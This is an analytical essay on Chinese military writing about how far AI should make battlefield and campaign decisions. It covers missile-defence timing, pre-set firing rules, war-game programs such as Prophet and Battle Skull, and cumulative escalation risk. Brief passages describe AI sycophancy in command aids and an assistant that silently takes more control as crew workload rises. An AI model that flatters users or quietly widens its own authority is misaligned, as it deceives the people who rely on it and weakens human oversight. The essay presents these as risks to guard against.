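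In 1991, American planners took roughly three days to turn proposed targets into a daily schedule for the whole air campaign. An aircraft already overhead needs closer to ten minutes to attack one newly spotted target. Even in 1991, the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery had a few minutes at most to respond to an Iraqi ballistic missile, so a series of times for such engagements alone would not have started at three days.

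Two months earlier, Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili had predicted in *PLA Daily* (2021) that a single intelligent weapon platform would complete its own "node-level" loop while a larger loop ran through many platforms and sensors across the battlefield. A missile might finish its loop in seconds while a headquarters spends hours choosing where to send missiles. The five figures seem to start with a headquarters' loop and end with a single aircraft's.

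The 2020 entry is also poor evidence for removing people from the decision. The best-known drones of that war, Azerbaijan's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s, had operators on the ground who watched the video and released the weapons. The cycle was short because one aircraft carried both the camera and the missile, so nobody had to pass the target to another unit. Even the ten-minute cycle of 2003 leaves time for a person to decide, since an officer who takes ten seconds to approve an attack uses less than 2 percent of it.

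Li Shihua and colleagues wanted the PLA to put resources in place early and shape the battlefield in its favour. They did not propose handing command to machines, and they warned that greater machine autonomy brings greater potential risk. On the same newspaper page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao advised troops to scatter after an attack, before the enemy can complete a loop against them, which gains time without speeding up anyone's decision.

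### Eight missiles and one operator

Defence against low-flying missiles is a better test of the argument from speed, because the curve of the earth limits how early a radar can see them. A common approximation gives the distance:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards.

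Suppose a radar stands 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The radar first detects it from about 28 kilometres away. The missile arrives about 92 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and about 32 seconds later if it flies at 850 metres per second.

If eight missiles appear at once and one operator needs ten seconds to approve a shot at each, the approvals take 80 seconds. That is too long against the faster missiles but seems just short enough against the slower ones.

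However, the operator cannot use all 92 seconds. The radar and computer might need ten seconds to work out the missiles' paths. If an interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and has to meet its target at least two kilometres away, it must also launch about nine seconds before a slower missile arrives, or five seconds before a faster one.

| | Missiles at 300 m/s | Missiles at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
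| Time from first sight to impact | 92 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Time to work out their paths | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Last launch before impact | 9 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time left for decisions | 73 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Shots one operator can approve | 7 | 1 |

In general, one person can approve every shot only if

n × H + M ≤ T

where n is the number of decisions, H is the time a person needs for each, M is the time the equipment needs and T is the total time available. The missile's speed affects mainly T, and an army can change the other terms. Two operators could deal with all eight of the slower missiles, because each would need only 40 seconds for four approvals. Eight operators could in principle deal with the faster ones, if each took a different missile. An operator who approved fire against the whole raid would make only one decision, though that stretches the meaning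 of "in the loop".

An army can also increase T by putting a radar on an aircraft. At 8,000 metres, the radar would have a horizon of about 378 kilometres against the same missile, which would give the defenders 21 minutes against the slower missiles and 7 against the faster ones. Real radars may not detect a small missile that far away. But even at a third of the distance, one operator could approve shots at all eight of the faster missiles if the aircraft could send its data to the battery.

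The enemy might shoot that aircraft down first, or fire 80 missiles instead of eight, so a commander cannot rely on the extra time. The argument from speed therefore holds for a battery or ship that has to face several fast, low missiles with its own radar, but not for tactical decisions in general.

A large number of targets can overwhelm an operator even when each one is slow. Fifty small drones detected five kilometres from a battery and flying at 50 metres per second would arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot could approve ten at most. American commanders face the same difficulty. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) quotes Lieutenant General Gainey: "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to."

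### Where PLA writers place the human

PLA writers have proposed different arrangements for different tactical tasks. Few use the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop", so the last column is an interpretation.

| Task | Proposal | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Yuan and colleagues (2019) give command to the machine; a *PLA Daily* article of December 2024 keeps the final decision with an operator | On or out of the loop for the first, in the loop for the second |
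| Network defence | Yuan and colleagues give command to the machine | On or out of the loop |
| Swarm attack | Zhao and Su (2024) let machines attack under authority given beforehand | In the loop for the mission, possibly out of it for each strike |
| Precision strike | Hao Fei and colleagues in *PLA Daily* let a commander decide on the strike and AI run it | In the loop before launch, adjustable afterwards |
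| Crewed aircraft leading drones | Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong in *PLA Daily* (2023) have a commander confirm key events | In the loop for key events, on the loop for the rest |

The two proposals for missile defence are incompatible only if all raids are alike. In the illustration, an operator has time to approve a shot at a single missile of either speed, but not shots at eight fast ones. An army could require approval for small raids and drop it for large ones. It would have good reason to keep approval where it can, since a mistaken shot might escalate the conflict.

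Network defence can be just as urgent. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. A technician who needed a superior's permission to disconnect a server would probably have been too late. But when an intruder has been reading a headquarters' email for months, officers can take an afternoon to decide whether to expel the intruder or keep watching.

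With swarms, the difficulty is mainly the number of decisions. If an operator took ten seconds to approve an attack by each of 200 drones, the last drone would wait more than half an hour. But the attacker usually chooses when to launch, so a commander can take that half hour, or longer, to review the targets before the swarm takes off. Changes during the attack are harder to handle, for example if several vehicles on the target list drive into a village.

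Hao Fei and colleagues set the firmest rule for keeping people in charge. Because they regard the targets of precision strikes as special and strategic, they require people to decide whether, when and how to strike. AI can then plan and run the action, either acting by itself under set rules or displaying its plan so that the commander can decide quickly. After launch, the commander may keep controlling the weapon or leave it alone, depending on the circumstances.

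Some of the weapons they describe are hard to reconcile with this rule. In a "lone wolf" attack, troops bring small robots into an area where they expect fighting, and the robots hide there. When the fighting begins, the robots choose a suitable time and place to approach the target, so the commander has decided only roughly when to strike.

This is probably because a hidden robot has to stay off the radio. The need for speed does not explain it, since a robot that can lie in wait may have hours. Hao and colleagues also cite the American search for Osama bin Laden, which they credit to big-data analysis. The Americans watched the compound in Pakistan for months before raiding it in May 2011, so the president had plenty of time to decide.

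### Pilots and drones

A pilot who leads several drones has to fly, watch the enemy and command a formation at the same time. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, of the National Defense University, warned in *PLA Daily* on 20 April 2023 that this workload could throw the formation into disorder. They wanted software to assess threats, replan tasks and turn the commander's intentions into instructions for the drones. The software would do some or even most of the fast, repetitive calculation, while the commander concentrated on complex decisions and confirmed key events. They mention a foreign system that alerts the commander when a key event is due.

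They also describe three degrees of control over a drone. A crew can receive its sensor data, control its payload as well, or control both its payload and its movements. They do not think more control is always better. An artillery unit that uses a reconnaissance drone to find targets needs the pictures, but flying the drone would distract the unit.

*Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a five-level scale. At the first level, the crewed aircraft and the drone exchange data through a ground station. At the second, the crew receives the drone's data directly. The crew controls the drone's payload at the third level, its flight at the fourth, and its launch and recovery at the fifth.

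The drone's abilities also grow along this scale. By the third level it can replan its tasks when the situation changes, and by the fifth it can learn and organise itself within a swarm. Human control and machine autonomy therefore rise together in this scheme, so a high level does not establish who decides to fire.

Lv, Ran and colleagues (2024), engineers at Beihang University and a state-owned electronics group, sort formations of crewed aircraft and drones by how much the drone decides. In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation*, they write that drones can support the crewed aircraft, make decisions with its help, or decide for themselves and work with it as equals. They say the last arrangement is difficult because people and drones are still far apart in intelligence.

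*Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat* (Lü, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to connect roles with kinds of air combat. The team includes staff of the PLA's Air Force Engineering University and a serving PLA unit. They argue that earlier research had not systematically explained how crewed aircraft and drones should work together in typical styles of combat, so engineers had little guidance on which technologies to develop.

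Lü and colleagues start with the roles and the logic of cooperation in each style. From these they work out what information the aircraft need to exchange and what decision-making technology they require. Their design has one layer for these requirements, one for technical research and one for simulation. They tried it on small, specific parts of an air-combat mission. Such simulations can test whether software performs its role, but not whether a pilot under fire would have time to perform theirs. If researchers this close to the air force still found the roles poorly analysed in July 2026, the air force probably had no settled public rule for dividing them.

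The style of combat matters partly because it changes how much time a pilot has to decide. In a hypothetical long-range fight, a drone fires from 60 kilometres away and its missile closes on the target at 1,200 metres per second, arriving in 50 seconds. If a pilot takes five seconds to approve the launch, the delay is modest. In a close fight at 1.5 kilometres, a missile closing at 600 metres per second arrives in 2.5 seconds. The pilot could hardly approve that shot individually, but could have decided beforehand whether the drone may attack that opponent.

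Flying and firing are also separate decisions. A drone has to turn at once to escape a missile, and it can be allowed to do so on its own without being allowed to kill anyone. Much of the Chinese technical work concerns decisions about flying. In *A review of autonomous maneuver decision methods for unmanned combat aerial vehicle*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) compare several methods in simulated air combat, aiming to make manoeuvre decisions faster and more accurate. That research is stronger evidence for letting a drone choose its own turns than for letting it choose its targets.

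Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *Research on MAV-UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision* that most research on drone air combat assumes full autonomy, and that few studies examine limited supervision by a crewed aircraft. This may be partly because full autonomy is easier to simulate, since a program can run thousands of duels without waiting for a pilot.

Foreign tests have moved autonomous air combat from simulators to real aircraft. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes a test in which AI software flew a Gripen fighter against one flown by a human. A person on board the AI-flown jet supervised, but the software reportedly acted by itself. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) reports that two fighter-like drones fired air-to-air missiles in late 2025, though people may have authorised those shots by radio.

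### Authority given in advance

A commander who sets limits beforehand for the air-defence battery at the port, in the earlier example, might write an order like this:

- **Rules:** fire only at objects that fly below 100 metres, move faster than 250 metres per second and do not answer an identification signal.
- **Zone:** fire only over the sea, within 25 kilometres of the port and away from the airline route.
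- **Time limit:** do this from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m., then stop unless the commander renews the order.
- **Veto:** display each shot for three seconds before launch, so that an officer can cancel it.

The order would protect a rescue helicopter, which is too slow to be fired on, and an airliner on its normal route. Only the veto could protect one of the country's own fighters that came home low and fast with a broken transponder.

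The veto is much weaker in a large raid. Suppose the officer needs three seconds to assess a shot. If eight shots appear together and all eight countdowns run at once, the officer can assess one, and the other seven go ahead without a human decision. If the system displays the shots one after another, the eight countdowns take 24 seconds, but only 17 are available against the faster missiles. The army would have to shorten the countdown, accept that some missiles will get through, or rely mostly on the rules and the zone.

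Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe on-the-loop control as control only over planning what the autonomous system does, whereas in-the-loop control lets the user start or stop the automation. They consider it an open question whether on-the-loop control gives better results when hypersonic weapons shorten the time available. Under their definition, the port commander's order would be on-the-loop control even without the veto.

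How much such an order settles also depends on the weapon. Li Shihua and colleagues divide intelligent weapons into three classes:

- **Rule-based** (规则型) weapons carry out tasks under set rules.
- **Adaptive** (适应型) weapons act on the commander's intent.
- **Deliberative** (慎思型) weapons adjust the operation themselves in line with an overall concept.

The port commander's order suits the first class. An adaptive weapon might receive only the instruction to protect the port, and would have to decide whether a ship launching drones counts as a threat.

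To write good rules, a commander must also foresee the situation. Li Shihua and colleagues expect future commanders to face incomplete intelligence, uncertain boundaries and unclear rules of engagement. A commander who does not know the rules of engagement cannot write them into a battery's software. Lv and colleagues found very little research on how pilots and drones should handle unexpected events, although such events are common and can make a prepared plan fail. A short time limit helps because the situation can change less in two hours than in two days.

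An alternative is to let authority shift during the fight. Lv and colleagues describe a design in which software continually adjusts the division of control between the crewed aircraft and the drones, with the pilot on the loop. They also describe an assistant that becomes more autonomous as the crew's workload rises, which may be when the crew is least likely to notice that the assistant has taken over. A pilot would need at least a clear signal of the change and limits that the software cannot widen by itself.

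### Delays caused by staff work

Much of the slowness that PLA writers complain about comes from staff work rather than reaction time. Suppose a campaign headquarters needs ten hours to revise a plan. The staff spend nine and a half hours collecting reports, drafting and checking, and the general takes half an hour to choose. If software cuts the staff's time by 80 percent, the whole process takes about two hours and 24 minutes. Removing the general as well would save only another 30 minutes.

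If the enemy is due to attack in six hours, faster staff work is enough. If the attack is two hours away, the headquarters could finish in time by removing the general from the process, but also by having the general decide in five minutes. Delegating the decision to a machine becomes necessary only when a person cannot decide before the deadline and could not have decided in advance. Some shots in missile defence and some responses to network attacks meet that condition, but writing a campaign plan seldom does.

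But better software will make the general look slower. In this example, the general's half hour goes from 5 percent of the process to about 21 percent. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that faster combat may lead armed forces to regard the human as a "temporal bottleneck". A headquarters could feel pressure to see the general that way even when it has time to spare.

Faster decisions may also be worse. Zhang and colleagues compare methods of assigning tasks to crewed aircraft and drones. When the aircraft divide the tasks among themselves, they respond quickly and can cope with disruption, but their overall plans are currently worse than those produced by central optimisation. Central optimisation, however, copes badly with large, changing battles. A headquarters with an hour to spare might therefore do better with a slower calculation and a commander who examines the result.

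Sometimes a commander gains by waiting. Si Libu's piece on timing, which *PLA Daily* printed beside Zhao and Lü's article, gives an example from the Chinese civil war. Nationalist forces were advancing through Shandong in a dense formation that the Communists could not break, and the Central Military Commission told its commanders to be patient. The commanders pulled back their main force and hid it. The Nationalists thought the Communists were preparing to retreat across the Yellow River and sped up, and their 74th Division moved ahead alone. The Communists surrounded and destroyed it at Menglianggu in May 1947. Software might have advised the same patience, but the commanders would have had time to consider that advice and decide for themselves.

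## Whether machines can make the judgements reserved for humans

Speed is no reason to hand a decision to a machine when a commander has time to make it. The usual reason for leaving such decisions to people is that they judge better, especially about campaigns and about war itself. Li Minghai wrote in January 2019 that people were more creative and flexible than machines, and the *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024 listed a lack of originality as one of AI's weaknesses. According to the Indian newspaper DT Next, the article also said that AI cannot reflect on its own actions, whereas a human commander can refine a plan as circumstances change.

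These are claims about ability, so tests can provide evidence against them. Some other arguments for human command do not depend on skill, so a program's success in war games would not weaken them. For example, a 2025 article in the same newspaper, described by War on the Rocks, argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

### The "AI commander"

Chen's 2024 South China Morning Post article, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, reported that a program at the National Defense University held "supreme command authority" in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. Its developers, at the university's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, kept it inside their laboratory, and it had no authority outside the games.

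The developers' aims were more modest than the headline. In *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) wanted a "virtual commander" that would imitate human decisions in a joint campaign, so that the PLA could test its plans in simulation without people. Somebody has to make new decisions whenever simulated events depart from the plan, and existing simulations had no software good enough to do it. (Chen dates the paper to May 2024, but it also appears in the journal's February 2025 issue.)

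Suppose a staff wants to simulate a landing plan 1,000 times, and each run takes six hours of a general's time. The general would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, while a virtual commander with enough computers might finish overnight.

Jia and colleagues based their design on the theory of naturalistic decision-making, which psychologists developed by studying people such as fire chiefs at work. In this theory, experienced people recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and recall a response that worked. They imagine how it would go this time and adopt it if they see no serious problem, seldom comparing it with other options.

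According to Chen, the program copies a human commander's experience, thought patterns, personality and even flaws. This suits a stand-in, because a program that commanded better than any human would give a misleading idea of how a plan would fare under a real general. But its designers were not trying to match the best human judgement, so the project is poor evidence on whether a machine could do so.

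In their abstract, Jia and colleagues present a framework for such a program but report no opponent, scenario or score. "Supreme command authority" therefore describes the program's position in the simulation, not how well it commanded.

### Prophet and other war-game players

A match against people is a harder test. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, built the war-gaming program Prophet. In 2017 Prophet played a team of experienced staff officers in a contest called 赛诸葛, roughly "a match for Zhuge", after the ancient Chinese strategist Zhuge Liang. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (張志威 [Zhang Zhiwei], 2026) reports that Prophet won by a wide margin but does not give the score. The score matters because war games involve luck, and a program evenly matched with its opponents would win at least four out of five games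 about 19 percent of the time.

Zhang Zhiwei thinks Prophet's main strength is estimating where hidden enemy units are and what they intend, using past data and a model of the opponent's behaviour, even when jamming blinds its sensors. Chinese analysts did something similar when they used MacArthur's record to forecast the landing at Inchon. If this description of Prophet is right, machines can also infer an opponent's plans, at least in a game with past matches to learn from. But Zhang Zhiwei was writing to warn Taiwan's navy about the PLA's progress, and may have overstated the program's abilities.

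In *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), researchers at Prophet's own institute, explain that war games differ from Go because they involve asymmetry between the sides, more realistic randomness and high-risk decisions. Because the sides are asymmetric, learning to defend an island does not teach a program to attack one. Randomness can make good decisions lose and bad ones win, so the program needs many more games to tell them apart.

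The institute also produced AlphaWar. In Chen's *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*, its developers say it passed a Turing test, because experienced military strategists who had played many rounds with or against it could not identify it as a machine. The test measures resemblance to a human player, so a mediocre human would pass it too. AlphaWar still trailed the best human strategists in coordinating units and using weapons. Coordination is a large part of a campaign commander's work, so the defenders of human command had a valid argument, at least for this program.

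The National University of Defense Technology developed a rival, Battle Skull (战颅), which learned partly from games between people and partly by playing itself. Zhang Zhiwei describes how its second version fought a simulated naval battle at China's national war-gaming competition in 2020. When enemy fighters tried to overwhelm its fleet, Battle Skull divided the air defence between its ships and its remaining aircraft, and used decoy tactics to make the enemy waste ammunition, all without human instructions. A program can therefore deceive an enemy, which writers on the art of war tend to treat as a human talent, though this example doesn't show that it can see through an enemy's deception.

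Zhang Zhiwei also writes that Battle Skull took part in the PLA's Joint Sword exercise around Taiwan in 2024, but cites only an opinion piece. Even if this is true, it does not show whether the program made decisions or only gave advice.

More recently, researchers at Prophet's institute have turned to large language models, as in *Decision technology based on large language model for wargame* (Wang Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Programs of Prophet's generation had little information beyond the game they played. A language model starts with broad knowledge of history, politics and military writing, which could help it in situations that no earlier game covered.

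### Decision aids for officers

Bo Huang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology used a language model in an aid for amphibious operations. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes their paper, published in March in the same journal as Jia and colleagues' work. The aid serves the headquarters of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. It sorts incoming reports by importance and points out what the commander still needs to know.

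Huang's team tested the aid in a simulated beach landing against five experts with an average of 12 years' service and experience in amphibious warfare research. Under electronic jamming, the aid recalled vital information with more than 90 percent accuracy, which the experts could not match. CW Pakistan also writes that the command team completed the OODA loop 43 percent faster than before.

Reports differ on what the 43 percent compares. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the program made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. CW Pakistan reports that officers still made the decisions and the aid helped them decide sooner. It is also unclear whether the time fell by 43 percent, which would shorten a ten-minute cycle to 5.7 minutes, or the rate of decisions rose by 43 percent, which would shorten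 it only to 7 minutes.

Neither version measures whether the decisions were good. Deciding 43 percent sooner does not help a battalion if the decision sends it into a minefield. The accuracy figure measures memory more than judgement, and even 90 percent is low for a plan that depends on many facts. If a plan depends on 20 facts and the aid has an independent 90 percent chance of recalling each one, it will recall all 20 only 12 percent of the time.

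CW Pakistan calls the system "autonomous" but also describes it as decision support. In the test it advised a command team, so the officers appear to have kept the final decision. CW Pakistan writes that the PLA has already deployed the system. That may be true, but Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, warns that it is hard to establish how far the Chinese and American militaries have adopted AI.

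The memory CW Pakistan describes holds battlefield reports. An aid that also learned from a commander's past decisions might save more time, but it could present the commander's habits as independent advice. *PLA Daily* warned of a similar danger in June 2026. The South China Morning Post quotes its article on "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong. If a general overrated night attacks, the software would recommend them, and the general would feel more confident without good reason.

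*Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny* ("China has sped up the hardest part of war") (Łysoń, 2026) describes a system for planning large air operations that the Chinese air force revealed in August 2026. The system ranks targets, assigns units and weapons to them and times the waves of an attack. The developers designed it for exercises with hundreds of targets. The air force tested it with live missiles and guided bombs, then used it in an exercise involving more than 100 tactical units. Humans make the final decision, and no published information suggests that the system can approve a target.

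This is closer to real campaign planning than a war-game match is, and it shows software doing much of the work that some writers reserved for campaign commanders. But Senior Colonel Deng Jianping, who led the development team, said the hardest part was turning the logic of battle into something a computer can calculate. Someone had to decide, for instance, how much destroying a radar is worth compared with destroying a bridge, so some of the judgement in a finished plan belongs to the people who built the system. The air force has not published how often officers had to correct the system's plans, or whether a conventional staff would have made better ones.

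### Scarce data on real wars

The Taiwanese researcher 謝沛學 (Xie Peixue, 2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, argues that AI has to prove itself in war games before it can contribute to military decisions. That is a reasonable minimum, but a program that wins has beaten its opponents under the simulator's rules, and the designers of those rules may have had little real combat to base them on.

China has not fought a war since its conflict with Vietnam in 1979. Kania's *Learning without Fighting* (2019) found that only a few serving generals had combat experience, and that the PLA's anti-piracy and peacekeeping missions were a limited substitute. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) describes China using AI, including detailed war games and predictive models, to make up for this. But the AI also needs data, and Zhang Zhiwei warns that a program trained on virtual battles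 may "overfit", or learn the peculiarities of the simulation.

Running more simulations does not correct a wrong estimate built into the simulator. Suppose a landing can succeed only if air strikes first destroy all eight of the enemy's coastal missile batteries, and the simulator gives each strike a 90 percent chance of success. The chance of destroying all eight is then 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, and simulating the landing 10,000 times would confirm that figure to within about one percentage point. If the true chance for each battery is 70 percent, the chance of destroying all eight is only 6 percent, and further runs would not reveal the error.

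Chinese state television reported in December 2025 that the PLA had begun its first large-scale trials of war games that year. Dozens of systems were on display, under the principle of "one war, one game" (一战一棋), with detailed rules for each conflict. Such rules can make the terrain and forces more realistic, but they do not supply the missing measurements of how weapons and frightened soldiers perform under fire.

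*Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for software to recommend military plans. Methods that learn from examples suit urgent, changing situations, but need clear rules and large, complete datasets. Methods that reason from written rules can handle uncertainty, but experts have to write the rules, and poor rules produce poor plans. Methods that search through possible plans are fast and widely applicable, but work poorly when situations are uncertain or changing.

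However, the shortage of data also limits people, since a general who has never fought a war has learned from exercises and books too. A large language model has probably been trained on more military history than any general has read, although reading about wars is not the same as seeing which reports are wrong during one. The shortage is most serious for programs trained entirely in one simulator. It is a weaker reason to think that an inexperienced human will judge better.

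### An enemy who attacks the data

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 tactical scenarios and scored the quality of their decisions from 0 to 1. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with normal information. Its score fell only to 0.74 when 40 percent of the information was missing, but to 0.48 when 40 percent of the intelligence was contradictory.

Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and may do better. False reports would also lead a human staff to make worse decisions, so the drop in score is not by itself a reason to prefer human command. But a program's high score with accurate data is a poor guide to how it would perform against an enemy who plants false reports.

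An enemy can make good software unreliable without breaking into it, by changing the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a program correctly recognises 90 percent of real missile launchers and mistakes 20 percent of decoys for real ones. In a simulation with one decoy for each launcher, 82 percent of the objects it identifies as launchers are real. If the enemy builds nine decoys for each launcher, the figure falls to 33 percent, even though the program's error rates are the same.

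Zhang Zhiwei recommends a similar approach for Taiwan's navy, which could generate false heat, sound and electronic signals to mislead the PLA's systems. False information could also mislead the Chinese air force's planner. Łysoń points out that, given the wrong position for a radar, the planner could very quickly produce an excellent plan based on a false assumption.

People have fallen for decoys throughout military history too, but an officer may have the advantage of being able to look for evidence outside the system. A commander who finds it odd that the enemy has so many launchers can telephone someone who knows the factory's output. Software could make a similar check if its designers gave it access to such sources. The advantage therefore belongs to whichever has more independent information, which in today's headquarters is often the human.

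### Unclear political aims

In a war game, somebody decides beforehand what counts as winning, and the program may receive points for ships sunk, ground held or losses avoided. In a real war, the leaders may disagree about the aim, keep it vague on purpose or change it.

In the Korean War, for example, American-led forces first fought to push North Korea back across the 38th parallel. After their success at Inchon in September 1950, they tried to unify the country by force. China intervened, and the Americans eventually settled for a border close to the old one. A program that had learned to defeat the North Korean army might have recommended the advance north as the fastest way to do so. But no score for territory or casualties could have been used to decide whether unification was worth the risk of war with China.

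Machines can still help with parts of such a decision. CSET found PLA requests for software that would use open-source data to support strategic decision-making. Such a program might estimate how likely a foreign government is to intervene, perhaps more accurately than the leaders' advisers. The leaders could use its forecast, but they would still have to judge how much they should be willing to risk.

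Human leaders do not always choose aims well, as the advance north showed. The simulated victories did not test whether Prophet or its human opponents could do so, because the organisers gave both their objectives.

### Originality and judgement

A mathematical discovery by a machine has since weakened the claim that machines lack originality. In May 2025, less than five months after the *PLA Daily* article repeated that claim, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve cannot have copied the new method, because nobody had published it.

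AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and revise computer programs. Separate software runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

The result refutes the general claim that a machine's output cannot be original. It also counts against the idea that a machine cannot refine its own work, since AlphaEvolve builds on what succeeded in earlier rounds. Some military staff work could be done the same way. A headquarters might have software generate hundreds of supply convoy routes, score each in a simulation and keep improving the best.

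But a mathematical problem does not react to attempts to solve it, whereas an enemy may notice which route the convoy is taking and lay mines there. Unlike war, the problem also comes with a definition of success, in this case the number of multiplications. And a program that fails can try again at once, losing only some computing time, while a failed landing may kill thousands of people, and the army may not get a second attempt.

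AlphaEvolve also received a reliable score for each attempt before it made the next. A general approving a campaign plan has to judge it before anyone has tried it. A simulation can score the plan beforehand, but that score is only as reliable as the simulation.

An army could test campaign judgement more directly by giving a human staff and a program the same unfamiliar campaign. A third team would plant false reports, and experienced officers would play the enemy without knowing whether they faced the staff or the program. If the program kept winning as the scenarios changed, it would be hard to argue that machines cannot exercise campaign judgement. A comparable test for the decision to go to war would first need agreement on what each outcome is worth, which is a large part of the decision itself.

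## Whether decisions can be sorted by level of command

A scheme that gives tactical decisions to machines and strategic ones to people assumes that each decision belongs to one level and that someone can tell which level before acting, but this is not always true. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance aircraft collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. Both pilots were making ordinary flying decisions, but the Chinese pilot died, China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days, and the two governments had to negotiate the wording of a letter of regret.

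### An aircraft shot down during a crisis

In the imaginary air-defence campaign, the leaders have decided to wait, and the foreign bombers are still outside the country's airspace. That night the battery at the port automatically shoots down a reconnaissance aircraft with eight people on board.

| Time | Who | What they know | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | The general | An attack could come at any hour | Widens the firing rules to cover anything that enters national airspace near the port and does not answer an identification signal |
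| 9 p.m. | The leaders | The adversary has secretly offered to withdraw its bombers at dawn | Tell only the foreign minister |
| 1.40 a.m. | An intelligence officer at the general's headquarters | The aircraft on the radar flies along the coast every night with a crew of eight | Logs it as routine |
| 2.14 a.m. | The battery's software | An object has crossed the boundary and does not answer | Fires |

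The shot is a tactical action by one battery against one target, but it may have the strategic effect of starting the war that the leaders had chosen to avoid.

The leaders knew about the offer and the intelligence officer knew about the aircraft, but nobody knew about both. The general had the best chance to prevent the shot, eight hours earlier, by asking which harmless aircraft the wider rules would cover. The narrower order in the earlier example, which allowed fire only at low, fast objects, would have spared this aircraft.

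The need for speed does not justify the shot either. By the horizon formula, a radar 20 metres above the sea could detect an aircraft flying at 9,000 metres from about 409 kilometres away. At 200 metres per second, the aircraft would take 34 minutes to reach the port even if it flew straight there.

Even someone with all the facts could not have been certain of the shot's effect. The American scholar Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The adversary's government chooses the response, so it helps to determine afterwards whether the shot was strategic.

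That government might choose restraint. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb a missile site if this happened, but Kennedy held back. People made every decision in that case, so requiring a human in the loop at the battery would not have prevented the shootdown. Like the software at the port, the officers lacked their government's view of the crisis.

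### Whether software can detect political sensitivity

Yuan and colleagues' exception for politically sensitive operations would not save the aircraft if the software had to detect the sensitivity by itself. Suppose the same aircraft flies the same course a week later, after war has broken out. It is now an ordinary military target, but the radar records the same height, speed and silence. Software that relies on the radar has to treat both flights alike, and a better algorithm would not help because the data from the two flights are the same.

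The leaders could make up for the missing information by ordering every battery to switch to manual control. They could do this without revealing the secret offer, but the order would have to arrive in time, and the software would only be responding to a switch.

Making human control the normal setting until war begins would be safer. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who replied to Sisson, suggests that China and the United States pledge to require human authorisation for any use of weapons in peacetime and routine encounters, such as air intercepts. An army could still keep the automatic mode for objects that fly like missiles, because a surprise attack also begins in peacetime and nobody can approve shots at eight fast missiles in 17 seconds. An enemy might disguise a missile by flying it high and slowly, but that would give the defenders time to decide.

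Armies also choose small actions because of their large effects. In March 2021, Hao Fei and colleagues wrote in PLA Daily that precision strikes attract attention partly because a small blow can subdue or deter an enemy. A February 2020 article that Iida summarises proposed using miniature drones for assassinations and described this as simpler, safer and cheaper than missile strikes or special operations. Killing a head of government with a small drone would take one tactical action, but a planner would know its importance beforehand, so the leadership could easily reserve that decision for itself.

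Actions that nobody intends as attacks are harder to reserve for higher levels of command. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned in PLA Daily that algorithm-controlled aircraft, underwater vehicles and network software make it harder to distinguish attack from defence and reconnaissance from strike. An opponent could mistake the actions of these systems for a direct attack. A drone with no authority to fire might therefore cause a strategic crisis just by selecting its route.

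### Small decisions that add up

A series of tactical choices can also add up to a campaign decision that nobody made. Suppose the general lets the software move two launchers at a time without approval, and attacks on the air base grow during the night. The software might move two launchers from the port to the air base four times. By morning the port would have four launchers instead of 12, and the air base 16 instead of eight.

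Each move was within the limit, but together they left the port largely undefended. The general would probably have wanted to make that choice. An enemy who understood the software might even have caused the moves by sending cheap drones against the air base before attacking the port. A limit on the total would help. For example, the software could need the general's approval once any site has lost a third of its launchers.

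Risks add up in the same way. If each automated encounter has a chance *p* of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident in *n* independent encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each encounter carries a one in 1,000 risk of an incident and there are 50 encounters a day, the chance of at least one incident reaches 63 percent after 20 days. A battery commander could reasonably accept the risk of each tactical encounter, but the cumulative risk is a strategic matter, because the leaders might never have accepted a 63 percent chance of an incident that could lead to war.

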